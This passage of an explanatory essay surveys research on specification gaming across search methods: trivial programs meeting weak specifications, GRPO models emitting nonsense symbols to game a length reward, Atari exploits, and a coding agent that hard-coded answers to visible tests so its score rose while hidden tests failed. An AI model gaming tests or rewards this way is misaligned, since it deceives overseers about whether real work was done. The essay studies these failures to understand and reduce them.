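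The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The reward includes partial credit, so it is not the share of programs that verified. Tan then inspected the programs the model had written for five of these tasks.

In one task, a puzzle about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be at least zero. The model wrote a program that always returned 0, which was useless even though the proof that it met the specification was valid.

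Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a helper function that computed the answer, $ab-a-b+1$, and the model's program called it. This program would satisfy someone who only wanted the area, but it was a failure for Tan, who wanted the model to learn to work out solutions for itself.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from such programs. In response, Tan had another language model rate a larger set of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, for how well each specification matched its description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. He kept 1,149 of them, and in a new training run on these tasks, the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247. That drop does not measure gaming alone, because the filter also removed the easiest tasks. When he later let the model see the verifier's error messages and try again, the share of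 programs that passed verification rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

The cowbell program shows exactly where the guarantee stops. Let $P$ be the program, $\varphi_{\text{given}}$ the written specification and $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$ what the designer wanted. The verifier establishes the first of these statements, and the designer needs both:

$$P\models\varphi_{\text{given}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varphi_{\text{given}}\Rightarrow\varphi_{\text{intended}}$$

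The first claim is that the program satisfies the written specification, and the second is that anything that satisfies it also does what the designer wanted. The second claim is false for the cowbells, since a result can be at least zero and still be wrong.

A proof about the program cannot establish the second statement, which is not about the program. To prove that statement formally, someone would have to write down $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$, and could then have given it to the verifier instead. At some point a person has to compare a written statement with an intention that exists only in someone's head.

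Tan's checks for altered specifications could not catch the cowbell program, because its specification was weak from the start.

Writing an adequate specification can be slow even for experts. Tan cites a project to check an advanced theorem in Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. A team of mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate result.

A proof also depends on the machine behaving as modeled. A proof about the logic diagram of Thompson's circuit would not have applied to the chip, because the diagram did not capture how the chip distinguished the tones.

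These limits make a readable specification especially useful. Anyone who sees that the only requirement is "at least zero" can tell that it does not describe a packing puzzle. People can also test a specification by offering it wrong answers. If the correct result for some input is 7 and the specification also accepts 0, it is too weak. This check requires a few cases with known answers but no program or proof, though it can miss faults in cases nobody tried. Checking specifications is also far less work than reading everything the model writes. Tan's first training run called the verifier about 200,000 times but used only 883 tasks, each with one specification.

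## Does the search method change how often scores are gamed?

Changing the search method might make gaming rarer. One published experiment comes close to testing this with the network and the score held fixed.

### One model, one reward, two searches

Qiu and colleagues wanted Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion weights, to give shorter answers. They trained it on just two questions, each paired with its shortest correct answer: "8" for 3 + 5, and "No" for a puzzle about whether penguins can fly. If the model gives answer $y$ and the shortest correct answer is $s$, the reward is

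$$R=-\left|\text{len}(y)-\text{len}(s)\right|$$

where len counts characters. Only length matters, so "7" or "#" earns as much as "8".

The study compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a widely used form of gradient-based reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies add random noise to the model's weights and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. Both methods produced 30 answers per question at each step and ran for 1,000 steps, with four runs per setting.

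In most GRPO runs, the reward also included a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the original model. KL divergence measured this drift. It is zero when two models give every possible next piece of text the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. Evolution strategies had no such penalty.

The table shows results on eight new questions for the settings with an average reward above 0.85. A rescaled reward of 1 means exactly the right length, and 0 means 2,000 characters off. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

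| Method | Reward | Drift from the original model | Gaming observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
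| Evolution strategies, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

When a model trained with GRPO gamed the reward, it produced short strings of nonsense symbols instead of words. A slightly larger penalty stopped this without lowering the reward, so the gaming could be fixed without changing the search method. But a suitable penalty has to be found by trial and error, and evolution strategies reached a similar reward without a penalty.

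The evidence is limited, though. Qiu and colleagues do not say how many GRPO runs gamed the reward, and they left the gamed models out of the averages. The table covers only eight runs of evolution strategies. None of them gamed the reward, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 31% (at the 95% confidence level). A reward of 0.919 also means that answers missed the target length by about 160 characters on average, so stronger optimisation might still have produced gaming. The table also does not report whether answers were correct, so it would not reveal a model that gamed the reward with wrong but intelligible answers, such as "7" for 3 + 5.

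The researchers, from Cognizant AI Lab, MIT, UCLA and the University of Texas at Austin, were presenting their own version of evolution strategies. Their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 lists reduced susceptibility to specification gaming among the method's advantages. They were fair to GRPO in one respect, because they tried eleven penalty weights and several learning rates for it but only three noise sizes for evolution strategies.

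### Why a cloud of copies might miss a narrow exploit

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that evolution strategies reward a neighbourhood of weights. An exploit that works only at one precise setting of the weights gains little, because it fails in most of the noisy copies.

Suppose a model has one weight, and the reward is 1 everywhere except on a spike of height 5. The spike is one tenth as wide as the noise scale $\sigma$. A search that scores a single point at the centre of the spike sees 5. Noisy copies centred there land on the spike only if their noise is within 0.05 standard deviations of zero, which happens about 4% of the time. Their average reward is therefore

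$$1+4\times P(|\epsilon|<0.05)\approx 1+4\times0.04=1.16$$

where $\epsilon$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The spike has almost disappeared. With two weights, and a spike equally narrow in both, the average would be only 1.006.

The discount depends on the exploit's width, and a high enough reward can outweigh it:

| Feature of the landscape | Reward at the centre | Average over noisy copies |
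|---|---|---|
| Spike, 0.1σ wide | 5 | 1.16 |
| Broad exploit, 4σ wide | 5 | 4.8 |
| Very wide region of honest solutions | 2 | 2 |
| Very tall spike, 0.1σ wide | 100 | 4.9 |

The averaged reward ranks the honest solutions above the small spike but below the broad exploit and the very tall spike. Many exploits in evolved creatures were probably broad. For example, a slightly altered version of Sims's tall creature is still tall and still falls over.

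The conciseness reward has a maximum, and a correct short answer reaches it, so no exploit could score higher. When the target is "Red", the answer "Red" and three nonsense symbols get the same reward. Averaging over noisy copies of the model could break that tie in favour of whichever answer the model still gives after small changes to its weights. Nobody has measured whether the nonsense answers were more sensitive to these changes.

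Qiu and colleagues also suggest that GRPO is more likely to find the exploit. GRPO picks each piece of text at random according to the model's probabilities. If the original model has a 0.1% chance of starting its answer with a nonsense symbol, 30 answers at each of 1,000 steps would include about 30 that start with it, even if that chance never rose, and training could reinforce the symbol each time. In the evolution-strategies runs, every copy always chose its most likely text, so the symbol could appear only if the noise made it the top choice. This could account for the difference even if the neighbourhood had no effect.

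Independent evidence supports the claim that evolution strategies find sturdier solutions. Lehman and colleagues found that walking controllers trained with evolution strategies tolerated random changes to their weights much better than controllers trained with policy gradients. But a controller that tolerates such changes doesn't necessarily do what the designer wants.

Qiu and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. One test would add noise to the weights of the GRPO models that game the reward. If the exploit is a narrow spike in reward, their reward should drop much faster than that of the models that answer properly. Another test would make GRPO choose its most likely text more often, which should reduce gaming if random sampling causes it.

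### What other teams found

No one seems to have published an independent repeat of the conciseness experiment. Other teams have checked two related claims, that evolution strategies learn tasks better than GRPO and that they change the original model less.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on four mathematics and reasoning tasks with two small models. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. On Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% for evolution strategies and 31.0% for the best reinforcement-learning method with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the same model, Abdi and colleagues measured 53.0% for evolution strategies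 and 56.4% for GRPO. They suggest that differences in software, settings or scoring may explain the disagreement.

They also found that continued training with evolution strategies damaged an older skill. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell about 10% from its best level, but it stayed stable under GRPO.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) trained a four-billion-weight model on four tasks in a row. After the first task, the model trained with evolution strategies had drifted slightly less on that task than the one trained with GRPO, much as Qiu and colleagues reported. Over the whole sequence, though, evolution strategies caused more drift on tasks other than the one being trained. The ratio of drift on other tasks to drift on the trained task averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for GRPO, although it varied widely between runs.

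Most of the movement in the weights seems to be random. If the noise has no effect on the score, each step of evolution strategies moves the weights in an arbitrary direction. Over $T$ steps with $N$ noisy copies, learning rate $\alpha$ and $d$ weights, the expected squared distance from the start is

$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\approx\frac{\alpha^2\,d\,T}{N}$$

With Hoy and colleagues' settings of $\alpha=0.00075$, $N=30$ and about four billion weights, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, while GRPO moved the weights only 1.0 and 1.8. A model's weights can evidently move far in directions that hardly affect the trained task.

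Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that such movement necessarily causes forgetting. They found that a small share of larger weight changes produced the gains on the task, and that models mostly kept their other abilities under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. They also found that GRPO tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives. In 15 of 18 comparisons where models were trained on easy problems and given 16 or 32 attempts at each test question, the GRPO model was less likely than the original model to answer correctly at least once. Evolution strategies improved this measure on average. A method that concentrates on a few ways of answering might also concentrate on an exploit once it finds one, but none of these three comparisons of search methods was designed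 to measure gaming.

### Two loopholes in Q\*bert

Evolution strategies can game a score. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used them to train networks to play Atari games. In one of them, Q\*bert, the player completes each level by hopping around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while enemies give chase.

Instead of completing the level, one network waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed it over the edge. Killing the enemy earned enough points to regain the lost life, so the network kept repeating the sequence. Another network completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. This triggered a bug in which the cubes flashed, the next level never began, and the points kept increasing. The score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

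The bug worked in only 8 of 30 test games with the same weights, and the network got a low score in the other 22. But a million points in each of 8 games averages about 270,000 over all 30, even if the network scores nothing in the others, so averaging over games would not have removed the incentive to exploit the bug. The exploit resembles the very tall spike in the table.

The Q\*bert experiment does not directly test the neighbourhood explanation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' version of the method ranks the noisy copies and combines the best ones, giving more weight to higher ranks. Because it uses the scores only to rank the copies, it does not optimise the plain average in the spike example. The experiment also had no matching runs of a gradient method, so it cannot show which kind of search would have found the bug more often.

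### Selecting answers without changing the model

Best-of-*n* selection uses no gradient and does not change the model's weights. The model writes $n$ answers, and the one with the highest score is returned. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a top-scoring exploit in any one answer, picking the best of 1,000 answers returns the exploit only about 0.1% of the time. If training ever finds and reinforces the same exploit, it can make the exploit routine. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls the general process amplification, in which optimisation increasingly favours the mistakes in a score, so an error that was rare in the original model may become common after selection or training.

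Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic comparison of search methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large scoring model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and tracked the larger model's score. With both methods, that score tended to rise at first and then fall as optimisation continued.

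If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the larger model's score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. In the first curve, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors catch up, so the score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is only about 5.9 even with 1,000 answers.

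Reinforcement learning drifted much further from the original model for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that drift is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike. This is a reason for caution about the low drift of evolution strategies in the conciseness experiment. Gao and colleagues also found that a drift penalty did not improve the larger model's score for a given amount of drift, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

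Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared four methods, including an evolutionary one. They built 72 simulated settings in which a model earns reward under written rules that contain loopholes. For 32 of these, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those loopholes to invented worlds. They gave each method the same number of attempts and measured the share of known loopholes it found.

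| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Best-of-*n* | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that reinforcement learning led on real regulations, but best-of-*n* led in the invented worlds, and evolutionary search was slightly ahead on the planted loopholes. The figures count the different loopholes each method found, not how often a single run gamed its reward. Best-of-*n* also received no information about loopholes that had already been closed, so the number of attempts was not the only factor that mattered.

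A drift penalty barely reduced the number of loopholes found in the three real-regulation settings where it was tried. This differs from the conciseness result, perhaps because a string of nonsense symbols is very unlike the original model's writing, while a plan to exploit an airline's ticket rules reads like ordinary advice.

### Search strategy and capability in coding agents

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared ways of organising a search around a coding agent, a language model that writes and tests software. They set 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, and the researchers kept back other tests that combined those features. The measure of gaming was the gap

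$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}$$

between the shares of visible and hidden tests passed.

Each agent used three search strategies. Linear search keeps revising one program, Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version so far, and AIDE branches from high-scoring versions. Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while the open-source OpenCode had its largest with AIDE. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the strategy mattered less than the model's capability. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps, even though nearly all the models passed almost every visible test. Three of the four researchers had helped develop AIDE, so they had little reason to understate the value of a good search strategy.

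The choice of search strategy could still determine whether an individual run ended with a gamed score. In one run, Codex wrote a genuine C compiler of about 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that returned stored answers for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it because its visible score was higher.

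Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together, such as database commands that could not share information about the same table. Such failures broadly fit the definition of specification gaming, but they may only reflect limited programming skill. The smaller gaps of stronger models are therefore weak evidence that these models are less prone to exploit a test. The three strategies are also much more alike than evolution strategies and GRPO are to each other. In all three, as in AlphaEvolve, a trained language model writes every candidate and the visible score guides the search.

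### Searching for novelty instead of a high score

A more radical change is to remove the fixed objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses a way to describe behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up. A candidate's score is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours on record:

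$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new behaviour and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of past behaviours. Suppose earlier robots stopped 2, 3 and 9 metres along a corridor, and $k$ is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5, while one that stops at 6 metres scores 3. If many later robots also stop near 6 metres, the score for stopping there falls.

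Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search with simulated robots in a maze where a dead end lay close to the goal. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal drew robots into the dead end and solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39. Once enough robots had visited the dead end, novelty search gave little reward for going there, so it moved on to other routes.

Novelty search avoids rewarding the same false solution indefinitely, but it does not select for the result the designer wants. In a large space, it may use all its evaluations on behaviours that are new but useless. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering ever further outside, and the method rarely found the goal.

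The description of behaviour can also be exploited. If a simulator bug threw a robot somewhere no robot had been, novelty search would reward it, just as Sims's jumping score rewarded creatures that exploited a collision fault. The designer also still needs a test to recognise a solution. In the maze, it was easy to check whether the robot had reached the goal. For a useful computer program, the designer might have to rely on incomplete tests like those that GenProg's patches passed.
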